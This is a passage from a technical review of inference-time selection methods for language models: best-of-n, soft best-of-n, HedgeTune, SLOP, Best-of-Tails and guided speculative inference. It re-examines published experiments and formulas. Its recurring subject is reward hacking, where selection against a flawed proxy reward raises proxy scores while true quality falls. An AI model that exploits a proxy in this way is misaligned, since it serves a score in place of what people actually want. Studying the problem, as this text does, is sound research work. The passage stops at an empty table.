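Estimates for large n are even less reliable. If n equals M, the formula above gives all the weight to the top-scoring answer, so the result depends on one lucky or unlucky label. With M = 100, the quantile version still gives the top answer 63% of the weight at n = 100. An apparent second peak near the end of the curve may therefore be noise, so it is sensible to consider only values of n well below M.

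HedgeTune's result also depends on where the "true" rewards come from. If a stronger reward model supplies them, HedgeTune finds the point where that model's scores begin to fall. If that model shares an error with the proxy, such as a preference for confident answers, both scores can keep rising while the quality people want declines. Checkable answers in mathematics or coding avoid much of this problem. The method in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several models and calibrates its weights on a small set of such verifiable samples or other trusted labels.

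### One setting for every prompt

HedgeTune produces a single setting for every request. Suppose half of all prompts have a true reward of 4u(1 − u), which peaks at the median proxy score, and the other half have the toy reward, which peaks at 0.92.

| n | Prompts with the early peak | Prompts with the late peak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
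| 12 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.47 |

The best shared setting is n = 4, which gives an average true reward of 0.52. Choosing the best n for each kind of prompt would raise the average to 0.67. A more accurate root finder can't close this gap, because the shared n is too high for half of the prompts and too low for the other half.

Mixing prompts can also bring back the second peak, even when each prompt's true-reward curve has only one, because the best shared setting depends on the average of these curves. Suppose the good answers have quantiles from 0 to 0.5 on half of the prompts and from 0.9 to 0.99 on the other half. Best-of-n has at most one turning point on each kind of prompt, but the average curve is that of the counterexample with every reward halved, so true reward again falls, rises and falls. The condition that makes the theorem hold must therefore be met by the average curve, and checking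 it on a few individual prompts is not enough.

Tuning the setting for each prompt would require true rewards for answers to that prompt, and a developer who had those could return the answer with the highest true reward. A developer could instead calibrate by category, for example with one setting for mathematics and another for open-ended writing. That would recover part of the loss if prompts in the same category have similar curves, but each category would need its own labelled answers. Changing the reference model or reward model can also alter the curves, and the developer would then have to recalibrate.

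## Experiments with altered and trained reward models

HedgeTune finds the right setting for the toy problem because the true-reward curve is known in advance. On a real language model, the curve depends on which answers the reward model gets wrong. Khalaf and colleagues measured it with deliberately corrupted scores, with small reward models they trained, and later with questions that have checkable answers. Aminian and colleagues ran a smaller comparison of a weak and a strong reward model.

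### Reversing the order of the best answers

The experiment with altered scores uses a single Reddit post, in which a 23-year-old asks how to date again after an eight-year relationship. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of the post with a Pythia model. They say the model has 1.4 billion parameters, but the model file listed in their appendix is the 1-billion version. They scored each summary with a reward model built on the same base model and trained on preferences between summaries.

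Those scores served as the true reward. To create a proxy with a known flaw, Khalaf and colleagues copied the scores but replaced those above a threshold with a − b × true reward, where a and b are positive. Above the threshold, a summary with a higher true reward therefore has a lower proxy reward. The flaw affected the top 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of summaries, depending on the threshold.

They report the probability that the chosen summary's true reward beats that of a randomly picked summary by at least 10%, estimated from 300 runs of the selection for each setting. A summary that barely meets this margin counts as much as one that far exceeds it.

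By this measure, best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson improved and then got worse as the average number of draws grew, while the proxy reward kept rising. HedgeTune located the points where performance peaked. When the flaw affected only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best β did about 10% better than best-of-n with the same pool, from about 50 draws on.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the published formula. If the formula reverses the order within the top 5%, the summary with the highest proxy reward is the worst of that group, which is still better than 95% of all summaries. The appendix converts both rewards to percentiles. A summary at the 95th percentile then beats a random one by at least 10 percentile points 85% of the time, and the other probabilities follow in the same way:

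| Rule | Mean true percentile | Chance of winning by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 50.0 | 40.5% |
| Best-of-50 | 96.3 | 86.3% |
| Best-of-1000 | 95.1 | 85.1% |
| Soft choice, β = 20, unlimited pool | 94.5 | 84.5% |
| Always the best summary | 100 | 90.0% |

Even a rule that always found the best summary would gain less than four points over best-of-50. Soft best-of-n at β = 20, the highest value Khalaf and colleagues tried, would do slightly worse than best-of-n. The 10% figure depends on details that the description doesn't specify. The experiment may have compared raw scores, for which a 10% margin can be much harder to reach, or used a harsher flaw than the formula describes.

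The way they chose β could also inflate the gain. They tried 150 values and compared the best one with best-of-n, and they describe no separate data for checking the choice. With 300 runs and a success rate of about 85%, each estimate has a standard error of about two percentage points. If the 150 values were equally good and their errors independent, the highest estimate would overstate the true success rate by about five points, because the winner's curse applies to choosing settings as well as answers. This bias would be smaller if the estimates shared random draws.

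A test on a single post also can't measure how much worse a shared setting performs when prompts differ. The summaries are often poor. One of the three that the paper prints begins "Teenage dating syndrome." Selection can improve results a lot in such a pool, but possibly much less in one where most answers are already good.

### Small proxies trained on another model's verdicts

In their next experiment, Khalaf and colleagues let the errors arise from training. The reference model was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions and answers, and not trained further on preferences. An existing dataset supplied 12,600 of its answers to each of 1,000 prompts, along with each answer's score from AlpacaFarm's own reward model, which had learned from human preferences. These scores served as the true reward.

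The proxies were far smaller, with 44 million parameters each. For each training example, Khalaf and colleagues took two answers to the same prompt and labelled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. They used 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 such pairs, with either all labels correct or a random 25% of them wrong. They trained four proxies with different random seeds for each combination, giving 32 in total. Each proxy then scored all 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, about ten million answers.

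The random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. Pairs are still labelled correctly three times out of four, so a large enough model could recover the correct order from enough data. Human labelling errors can be harder to correct. If people consistently prefer longer answers, for example, more data only reinforces that preference in the proxy.

The results are curves of true reward against the average number of draws, and the curves differ in shape. In some runs, true reward rose and then fell, even when every training label was correct. This pattern was more pronounced with label errors and easier to see in proxies trained on fewer pairs. In other runs, true reward fell as soon as selection began. Some proxies trained on noisy labels, with 20,000 and 80,000 pairs, showed what Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking, where true reward fell or stayed flat for small and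 medium pools, then rose sharply for large ones. Khalaf and colleagues don't report how many of the 32 proxies followed each pattern.

In the grokking runs, trained reward models also produced the kind of curve on which HedgeTune can return the worst setting.

The effect of training data is puzzling. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that errors may surface earlier in a proxy trained on more pairs, so that true reward declines at once. But a proxy trained on eight times as much data should usually be more accurate, and Aouad and colleagues found that more preference data raises the peak. Overfitting is another possible explanation, since the proxies were trained for five passes over the data and could have learned some of the wrong labels. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

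When a proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was no selection at all, which means n = 1 for best-of-n, μ = 0 for Best-of-Poisson and β = 0 for soft best-of-n. Each of these returns an ordinary answer from the reference model. Hedging can therefore prevent a bad score from doing harm, but it can't produce a gain from it. If the score is unrelated to true reward, every setting gives the same average quality, and selection only wastes computation.

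A reliably wrong score still contains information, which a negative β could use by favouring low-scoring answers. Aminian and colleagues note that as β goes to minus infinity, the rule becomes worst-of-n, which returns the answer with the lowest score. If true reward and proxy quantile covary negatively, a slightly negative β with at least two draws would beat the reference model. Both groups restrict β to zero or more. A developer whose calibration set revealed such a proxy would probably replace it.

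In the runs where true reward rose and then fell, soft best-of-n with a suitable β matched the highest true reward of best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson, then stayed almost flat as the pool grew. The theory predicts this because soft best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution at a fixed β. Soft best-of-n can therefore prevent much of the drop in true reward from drawing too many answers, but the experiment doesn't show that it reaches a higher maximum true reward than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

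Khalaf and colleagues describe no held-out prompts for this experiment either. They appear to have chosen the best setting for each proxy from the same curves they report. With 800 prompts, random error should distort these curves much less than it could distort the results for the single Reddit post. Khalaf and colleagues don't test whether a setting chosen on one set of prompts works on another. The training pairs also came from the same collection of answers, and the researchers don't say whether the training prompts overlap with the 800.

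Because the true reward comes from AlpacaFarm's reward model, the experiment can't detect mistakes that this model shares with the proxies. Human-judged quality might peak earlier or later than these curves do.

### A weak and a strong reward model on adversarial prompts

Aminian and colleagues used existing reward models to test whether a soft choice helps more when the reward model is worse. They used the language model OLMo-2 1B to answer prompts from AttaQ, a set of questions written to provoke harmful answers. The strong reward model was ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, and the weak one was Beaver, with 7 billion. A language model acting as a judge supplied the true reward.

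With Beaver, the quality of the chosen answers fell when n was large, and soft best-of-n reduced the decline. Aminian and colleagues conclude that smoothing helps most when the proxy is poor. They plot the results for several values of β but don't state the size of the gain in the text.

The claim is that for a given n, some β outperforms best-of-n. Someone who sees all the curves can pick out that β, but a developer has to choose it beforehand, and the comparison doesn't measure how often such a choice would succeed. Values of β also don't transfer easily between the two reward models unless the models' scores have the same spread.

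The two reward models may also differ in what they were trained to score, as well as in accuracy. Beaver comes from Safe RLHF, a project that trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. If the experiment used the helpfulness model, large pools may have done badly because that model gives high scores to answers that comply with harmful requests. A developer could then address this consistent difference more directly by adding the harm score than by weakening the selection.

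ArmoRM is called strong relative to the true reward, which here means the judge, so any errors the two share would again go unnoticed. The one-billion-parameter generator adds another uncertainty because it may refuse harmful requests clumsily or inconsistently. A generator with more safety training might produce few harmful answers for the reward model to favour, even in a large pool.

### Questions with checkable answers

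Answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions are either right or wrong, so experiments on them don't need a model to supply the true reward. Khalaf and colleagues added experiments of this kind in the November 2025 version of their paper. In slides for the NeurIPS conference, they report that hedging reduced reward hacking on benchmarks including MMLU Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions. They stress that this held even for reward models with 8 billion parameters. The slides plot the effect but don't state its size.

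According to an outside summary of the conference version, Khalaf and colleagues scored answers written by GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku with a different reward model for each benchmark: InternLM-2 1.8B for MMLU Pro, Llama-3-OffsetBias 8B for MATH, and Skywork-Llama-3.1 8B for GPQA. The answers came from PPE, a public benchmark for reward models introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024).

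That benchmark also measures how well these reward models distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It uses the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, the Skywork model scores 0.678 on MATH but only 0.560 on GPQA, the benchmark on which Khalaf and colleagues used it. OffsetBias scores 0.617 on MATH. Averaged over five benchmarks, InternLM-2 1.8B scores 0.536 on answers from GPT-4o mini and 0.504 on answers from Claude 3 Haiku.

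A reward model with 8 billion parameters can therefore still be poor at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The earlier model with normally distributed scores gives a rough estimate of the effect on best-of-n. Suppose the standard deviation of scores is 10% larger for wrong answers than for correct ones. With the area of 0.560 on GPQA, the best wrong score catches up with the best correct one at around 12 draws. With the area of 0.678 on MATH, this takes about 18 billion draws. The same reward model could thus produce an early decline on GPQA and none on MATH at any practical pool size.

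These experiments avoid the objection that a model produced the true rewards, but they define quality more narrowly. A correct final choice earns full credit even if the reasoning is wrong, and on a multiple-choice test some wrong reasoning will reach the correct option by luck.

### Independent tests

Gui and colleagues come closest to an independent check, because they used the same public collection of answers. The collection has 32 answers per prompt from four generators (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B). The researchers applied 13 trained reward models to five tasks and calculated accuracy for every n up to 32.

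Only one of the 65 combinations showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B on the MBPP+ programming problems, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower by n = 32. Three other reward models lowered accuracy on MBPP+ from the second draw onward. The losses were 17.1 points for InternLM2-7B, 16.5 for Starling-7B and 7.6 for Nemotron-340B, by far the largest model mentioned in these experiments.

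No combination involving MMLU Pro, MATH or GPQA met that strict test. This suggests that a decline within 32 draws is uncommon on these benchmarks, and that experiments on selected pairings may exaggerate how often it happens. The result doesn't refute Khalaf and colleagues, who looked at particular generators. Gui and colleagues found that the risk depends on the pairing of generator and reward model, so a decline with one generator can disappear in an average over four.

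Gui and colleagues also used half of the prompts to choose a limit on n and the other half to measure the result, then swapped the halves, which gave 130 tests. The limit brought a statistically clear gain in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA. With so many tests, the single gain on GPQA could easily be due to chance.

Across all 65 combinations, a soft choice based on the answers' ranks was on average 0.7 percentage points more accurate than best-of-32, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 1.6 points. Limiting n did about as well. Nearly all of the soft choice's benefit came from the six MBPP+ combinations in which the top-scoring answers were worse than average, where it gained 9.2 points. The two averages imply that it lost about 0.2 points on the other 59. Because the soft choice slightly reduces accuracy when the reward model is reliable, applying it everywhere makes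 sense only if failures are common or severe enough to outweigh that loss.

In another experiment with much larger pools, Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K. Four reward models scored the answers, and none showed a statistically clear decline when given both the question and the answer. They then altered the reward models' input but kept the same answers. Rank accuracy in the table is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one wrong answer, in which the reward model scores the correct answer higher.

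| Reward model and input, MATH-500 | Rank accuracy | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B, question and answer | 0.741 | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Tulu-3 8B, answer only | 0.581 | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Tulu-3 8B, question masked | 0.698 | 96 | 0.8 points, not significant |
| Tulu-3 8B, another question substituted by shuffling | 0.613 | 16 | 1.0 points, not significant |
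| Skywork Qwen3-4B, question and answer | 0.812 | 256 | none |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B, another question substituted by shuffling | 0.639 | 8 | 2.3 points, not significant |

The one clear decline occurred when Tulu received the answer alone. Masking the question while keeping the normal conversation format caused no clear decline, so the missing question may not have been the cause. The answer-only input also changed the format, which Gui and colleagues consider an important alternative explanation. A formatting mistake in a deployed system could therefore move the best n from 64 to 4 without any change to the language model or the reward model. A calibration set would reveal this only if its scores came from the same faulty setup.

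Gui and colleagues did not run Best-of-Poisson or HedgeTune in these comparisons, so their results show how often the problem occurs but provide little evidence of how well those two methods solve it. The generators that all three groups used also predate 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so selection has less to improve, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for a reward model to recognize.

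## Later methods that adapt the tilt or combine several models

Soft best-of-n uses one reward model, applies the same β to every prompt, and draws all of its candidates from the model the developer wants to improve. Newer methods relax these restrictions. SLOP combines the scores of several models, Best-of-Tails adjusts the selection rule to each prompt, and guided speculative inference draws most candidates from a smaller model.

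### SLOP: a weighted product of models

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* adds a second setting to the tilted distribution, an exponent α on the reference model's own probabilities:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^α · exp(β r(y)).

At α = 1 this is the ordinary tilt. A larger α favours answers that are likely under the reference model. If two answers have equal rewards and reference probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, the first is twice as likely as the second at α = 1 and eight times as likely at α = 3. At α = 0 the reference probabilities have no influence. As α goes to infinity with β fixed, only the answer most likely under the reference model remains.

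To approximate this distribution, the method draws n answers from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to exp((α − 1) log π_ref(y) + β r(y)). The coefficient of log π_ref(y) is α − 1 because the sampling already supplies one factor of π_ref. This is therefore soft best-of-n with a modified reward.

The same formula can include more models. A sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP, multiplies the probabilities of several language models, each raised to its own weight ωᵢ. A reward model enters the product as exp(r). In a classical opinion pool the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, but SLOP allows any values. Large weights concentrate the choice on fewer answers, and a negative weight favors answers to which that model gives a low probability.

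The algorithm fits the weights on a calibration set with true rewards. For each prompt, it computes the probability of selecting each answer in a pool and averages the true rewards, weighted by these probabilities. It starts with a weight of 1 for every model and adjusts the weights by gradient ascent to raise this average across prompts. It can also subtract a penalty on large weights, because if a model's scores are reliable enough, the average keeps rising as that model's weight goes to infinity.

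With a single reward model and no penalty, the derivative with respect to β is the covariance between true reward and proxy reward within each pool, averaged over pools. Setting it to zero gives the correct condition for tuning soft best-of-n from the HedgeTune discussion above, applied to raw scores instead of quantiles. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* therefore describes the version with α = 1 and β ≥ 0 as essentially HedgeTune. If there are several peaks, gradient ascent can stop at a lower one.

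### A reward model that is usually wrong

The paper first tests the two-setting version on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images. LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, supplies the answer probabilities. An artificial reward model favors the right option at a rate the researchers control. They tune α and β on 200 questions and measure accuracy on the other 4,041.

Without the reward model, sampling from LLaVA gave 63.4% accuracy, and always taking its most likely answer gave 66.1%. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, roughly the rate of random guessing, the version restricted to β ≥ 0 set β to zero and gained nothing from the reward model. The unrestricted version set β to a negative value and did better.

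A hypothetical four-option question shows why. Suppose the reward model gives 1 to one option and 0 to the rest, and the option it scores 1 is correct with probability a. Suppose also that its errors are spread evenly over the wrong options and are independent of the language model's errors. By Bayes' rule, a score of 1 should multiply an option's odds against any other option by 3a/(1 − a), so β should be the logarithm of that factor, which is 1.95 at a = 0.7, zero at a = 0.25, and −1.10 at a = 0.1.

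### Sampling from the combination or taking its maximum

The second experiment uses GSM8K. Four small language models score the answers in place of a separate reward model: Gemma 3 1B, Qwen2 1.5B, Qwen3 0.6B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each score is the average log-probability the model gives to the answer's tokens, so long answers don't score lower just because of their length. Each model also takes a turn as the reference model, generating up to 200 answers per question. The researchers tuned the weights on 200 question-answer pairs and tested them on the other 1,119.

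Two methods use the tuned weights. One samples an answer with the SLOP probabilities, and the other takes the answer with the highest combined score. The table gives accuracy averaged over pools of 20 to 200 answers. Its last column shows the strongest of five best-of-n baselines, which used either one model's score or the unweighted sum of all four.

| Reference model | One draw | SLOP, sampling | SLOP, maximum | Strongest best-of-n |
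|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% | 63.2% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% | 75.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 84.5% |

Taking the maximum did better than sampling with all four reference models, even though the researchers had tuned the weights for sampling. With Gemma, taking the maximum beat the strongest best-of-n baseline by 3.4 points, compared with 0.8 for sampling.

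The paper explains this advantage with a model of yes-or-no questions. Let L be the log-odds that the combined score gives to the correct answer, and suppose L is normally distributed across questions with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Picking the higher-scoring answer is correct whenever L is positive, which happens 84% of the time. Sampling is correct only about 70% of the time, because it sometimes returns the lower-scoring answer even when the higher-scoring one is right. Multiplying all the weights by 10 raises sampling's accuracy to almost 84% and leaves the maximum's accuracy unchanged. Randomness can only reduce accuracy in this model, because an answer with a higher combined score is always more likely to be right.

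Adding models helps most when they make different mistakes. If four models each have log-odds with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, the best combination is correct 98% of the time when their log-odds are independent but 90% when every pair has a correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would reach only 92%.

The tuned weights in the GSM8K experiment suggest that selection depended mostly on one model. With Gemma as the reference, Phi-3.5-mini gets a weight of 33.9, Qwen3 10.2, Qwen2 2.6 and Gemma itself about zero. At a weight of 33.9, a difference of 0.1 in Phi's average log-probability changes the odds of selection by a factor of about 30. The experiment therefore consists largely of a strong model choosing among a weak model's answers. Anyone who can run Phi as a scorer could instead have it answer each question once, which gives 81.5% accuracy, compared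 with 62.8% for the best SLOP result with Gemma. When Phi did generate the answers, SLOP did no better than the strongest baseline.

Averaging the log-probabilities also changes the distribution the method samples from. For a 100-token answer, a weight of 33.9 on Phi's average is equivalent to raising Phi's probability for the whole answer to the power 0.339. This exponent is smaller for longer answers, so the resulting distribution isn't the one described by the paper's convergence result, which is a product of probabilities with fixed exponents.

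The researchers also tried setting the weights with a formula instead of gradient ascent. The formula uses the mean and covariance of the score differences between correct and incorrect answers, and it is optimal when those differences are normally distributed. This reached 76.2% with Qwen3, close to the tuned result, but 43.4% with Gemma, no better than a single draw. The covariance matrix was nearly singular for Gemma, so small errors in estimating it could greatly change the weights. Giving every model a weight of 1 produced 55.5%.

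### Best-of-Tails: a different rule for each prompt

SLOP uses the same weights for every prompt. Hsu and colleagues instead use the scores in each pool to choose a rule between soft best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism, the more cautious method from Huang and colleagues. The algorithm has four steps.

1. It draws n answers and rescales their proxy rewards to lie between 0 and 1.
2. It takes the K highest rewards, where K is about √n, and measures how close they are to the maximum of 1. If r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th highest reward, the measure is

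   κ = average over i = 1, …, K of log[(1 − r₍K+1₎)/(1 − r₍ᵢ₎)].

Statisticians call this the Hill estimator.
3. It sets τ = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is normally the median κ across prompts. (The paper writes τ as α, which is unrelated to SLOP's α.)
4. It returns an answer with probability proportional to [1 + (τ − 1)βr]^(1/(τ−1)).

As τ approaches 1, the weights approach exp(βr), the weights used in soft best-of-n. At τ = 2, they are 1 + βr, which grows only linearly in r.

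Suppose a pool of 16 has top rewards of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. Then K is 4 and κ is 0.82. With κ₀ = 0.1, which Hsu and colleagues used for one of their plots, τ is 1.89, close to the linear rule. If the top five rewards are 0.52, 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.48, κ is only 0.05 and τ is 1.33.

When many answers score close to the maximum, so that κ is large, Hsu and colleagues recommend caution because sharper selection gains little proxy reward and increases the possible effect of scoring errors. When high scores are rare, they recommend exponential weights to find them. They derive both recommendations by comparing approximate upper bounds on regret, but here too a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

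κ also contains no information about whether the high scores are correct. A perfect reward model and a useless one that produced the same list of scores would get the same τ. The rescaling matters as well, since many reward models have no natural maximum. If the developer in the first example had assumed a maximum 1.5 times as high, κ would have been 0.16 instead of 0.82. Using the median for κ₀ partly compensates, because a different maximum usually shifts κ on other prompts in the same direction.

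The estimate is noisy in small pools. Its standard error is roughly κ/√K, which is 50% of κ with 16 answers and 18% of κ with 1,024. Hsu and colleagues warn that the noise can make τ unreliable below about 50 answers, and that score distributions with several peaks can make the estimate inaccurate.

### A missing constant in the weights

The rule Hsu and colleagues published doesn't solve the optimization problem they derive it from. The problem is to maximize proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, with τ determining the kind of penalty. The exact solution subtracts a constant from every reward so that the weights average 1, and it gives zero weight to answers below a cutoff. Subtracting the constant doesn't change the selection probabilities when the weights are exponential, but it does when they are linear or powers. Such a constant appears in the last line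 of the proof, but the algorithm leaves it out.

The difference is large. The table shows the average proxy reward for β = 20, an unlimited pool and rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Rule | As published | With the constant |
|---|---|---|
| Soft best-of-n, τ → 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Median prompt, τ = 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Linear weights, τ = 2 | 0.65 | 0.89 |

Without the constant, raising β soon stops making a difference. At τ = 1.5, the published weights approach r², which gives an average reward of 0.75, the same as best-of-3. With the constant, the average approaches 1.

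Hsu and colleagues tested three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They paired each language model with four reward models, generated 4,096 answers per prompt, and drew pools of up to 1,024 from those answers. They also tested a Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, using AlpacaFarm's own reward model as the true reward.

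In the Best-of-Tails plots, best-of-n and soft best-of-n often lose true reward when the pool is large, and the cautious rule levels off early. Best-of-Tails avoids this decline and usually reaches a higher true reward than the cautious rule. It beats every alternative on MATH with Mistral-7B and a 2-billion-parameter reward model. It roughly matches best-of-n on MMLU with Llama-3-3B, and behaves like the cautious rule on GSM8K with Gemma-2-2B. The paper has no table of accuracies and doesn't state how large the gain over soft best-of-n is.

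If the experiments used the formula as published, the missing constant may have made the cautious rule level off early. Best-of-Tails could also owe its advantage over soft best-of-n to weaker selection. In the even-scores example, soft best-of-n needs a β of only about 3.1 to match the average proxy reward of Best-of-Tails at β = 20 and τ = 1.5. When Hsu and colleagues varied β, they compared the rules at equal values, even though the same β can produce very different strengths of selection. It would be fairer to match the rules on average proxy reward and then check whether adjusting τ to each prompt still helps.

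### Guided speculative inference: candidates from a smaller model

Another problem is the compute needed to generate many answers. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses a small model with distribution π_S to draft candidates for a large model with distribution π_B. The target is the large model's tilted distribution, proportional to π_B(y) · exp(β r(y)).

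Applying soft best-of-n directly to the small model's answers would approximate the wrong distribution, because answers that the small model favours would appear too often. Multiplying each weight by π_B(y)/π_S(y) corrects this. It is equivalent to replacing the reward with

r̃(y) = r(y) + (1/β) · log[π_B(y)/π_S(y)].

If the small model is twice as likely as the large one to produce an answer, the correction halves that answer's weight. The large model can compute the probability of an existing text in a single pass, which is much faster than generating the text one token at a time.

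The method builds a solution one reasoning step at a time, and a process reward model scores each unfinished solution. The small model drafts n versions of the next step, and the method picks one by soft best-of-n with the corrected rewards r̃. It keeps that step if its r̃ is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the large model generates n versions, and the method picks one of those by ordinary soft best-of-n.

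In one example, the small model had to divide 233 by 43 and wrote 5.488 instead of 5.4186. The reward model gave this step 0.998 out of 1, but the corrected reward was 0.148. At the β of 20 that Geuter and colleagues used, this gap means the large model was about 24 million times less likely than the small one to write the step. The method rejected the step, and the large model then wrote the right number. The correction can catch some errors that the reward model misses, but it also rejects correct steps that the large model would word differently.

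The method can fail in the other direction when the small model generates text that it had given a very low probability. On a biology question, a nonsensical step about a cranial nerve got a corrected reward of 3.06, and the method kept it. Since the reward can't exceed 1, the large model's probability for this text must have been at least e⁴¹ times the small model's, a ratio large enough to outweigh any reward.

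### The guarantee and its constant

Geuter and colleagues prove that, for rewards between 0 and 1, a single corrected soft choice is within ε nats of the large model's tilted distribution if

n ≥ [(χ² + 1) · e^(2β) − 1]/(e^ε − 1),

where χ² is the average of (π_B/π_S − 1)² over the small model's outputs. They estimate χ² at 1.5 on average for one pair of models and 3.9 for another on 50 problems from MATH500, with a maximum of 155 for a single step. With χ² = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires about 200 drafts. At β = 20, the value in their experiments, it requires about 7 × 10¹⁸.

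That number is so large mainly because the last step of the proof replaces the average weight Z with its smallest possible value, 1. If half of the large model's steps earn a reward of 1, Z is at least e^β/2, and keeping Z in the formula reduces the requirement from 7 × 10¹⁸ drafts to 105. Like the bound for soft best-of-n, the published guarantee reflects a worst case in which well-scored steps are extremely rare.

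This theorem doesn't cover the rejection rule. For the full method, Geuter and colleagues prove a weaker result, that the shortfall in expected true reward relative to the tilted distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. They assume, among other things, that the large model's soft choice is at least as likely as the corrected one to pass the threshold. Both results apply to a single reasoning step, and differences can add up across steps. If each of ten steps may differ from its target by up to 0.1 nats, the whole solution may differ by up to 1 nat.

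### Time saved and accuracy lost

The experiments used two pairs of models: Qwen2.5-Math with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model scored the steps. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks (MATH500, OlympiadBench, Minerva Math, GSM8K and the science and mathematics part of MMLU). Each time is the reported seconds per step multiplied by the average number of steps.

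| Models and n | Guided: accuracy | Guided: time | Large model: accuracy | Large model: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, n = 1 | 54.4% | 2.9 s | 58.2% | 3.6 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math, n = 4 | 59.5% | 4.6 s | 61.3% | 5.8 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math, n = 16 | 60.0% | 8.2 s | 62.1% | 9.9 s |
| Qwen2.5-Math, n = 256 | 60.7% | 75 s | 62.5% | 65 s |
| Qwen3, n = 1 | 61.5% | 8.4 s | 67.5% | 13.7 s |
| Qwen3, n = 4 | 65.2% | 15.0 s | 68.9% | 20.7 s |
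| Qwen3, n = 16 | 66.9% | 33.3 s | 69.4% | 45.1 s |

With four drafts per step, guided speculative inference took 22% less time than soft best-of-4 on the large Qwen2.5-Math model and 28% less on the large Qwen3 model. It was also 4.0 and 8.6 points more accurate than soft best-of-4 on the small models. It did better than reward-guided speculative decoding, an earlier method that keeps a draft if its uncorrected reward is high enough. At n = 4, that method kept about 95% of the drafts on Qwen2.5-Math and 97% on Qwen3, so its results stayed closer to the small model's.

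The method saves less time as n grows. On Qwen2.5-Math the saving had disappeared by n = 64, and at n = 256 the method took longer than the large model. Scoring takes much of the time in large pools, and the drafted solutions also tend to have more steps.

Comparing the methods at equal n also obscures the simpler option of drawing once per step from the large model. With Qwen3, this was 67.5% accurate and took 13.7 seconds, which was faster and more accurate than guided inference with four drafts. Even with 256 drafts, guided inference reached only 67.2%. On Qwen2.5-Math, guided inference with four drafts beat a single draw from the large model by 1.3 points but took about one second longer.

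These experiments also provide little evidence about the value of a soft choice. At β = 20, a step that scores 0.2 higher than another is about 55 times as likely to be picked, so the rule is close to best-of-n. Geuter and colleagues varied β from 0 to 1,000 and found that β = 20 worked best overall, though other values did better for some n. Changing β also changes the correction, which is proportional to 1/β, and therefore affects how many drafts pass the threshold.

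### Other work in 2026

Sriraman and Block (2026) return to ordinary best-of-n in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They judge selection rules by win rate instead of expected true reward, because developers usually train and evaluate reward models on pairwise comparisons. Best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward hacking under this measure. They propose a simple variant that provably eliminates reward hacking while keeping the best possible statistical performance, and they prove that some earlier approaches are suboptimal for win rate. A rule designed to maximize expected true reward may therefore be the wrong choice for a developer who cares how often users prefer the new answer.

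*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) keeps the selection rule and studies how to choose n. On GSM8K, with answers from three language models and an OpenAssistant reward model, the proxy reward rises with n while accuracy peaks and then falls. The paper's estimator, BoN-DR, uses sampled answers to evaluate best-of-n and select n. It adds a statistical correction to a model of the true reward, so its confidence intervals remain valid in large samples even if its model of the true reward is wrong. HedgeTune returns a single threshold without estimating its uncertainty.

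## Is a softer choice better than drawing fewer samples?

A soft rule can beat best-of-n at the same pool size but lose to it at the best pool size for best-of-n. In the toy problem used to check HedgeTune, soft best-of-80 with a well-chosen β has an expected true reward of about 0.67. Best-of-80 gets 0.32, while best-of-12 gets 0.68 with less than a sixth of the samples.

Soft best-of-n becomes best-of-n as β goes to infinity, so a search over β that includes very large values will always find one that does at least as well as best-of-n at the same n on the data used for the search. A gain over best-of-n at its own best n is much stronger evidence that a softer choice is better than drawing fewer samples.

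### The baselines behind the reported gains

| Experiment | Result for the softer rule | Best-of-n used for comparison |
|---|---|---|
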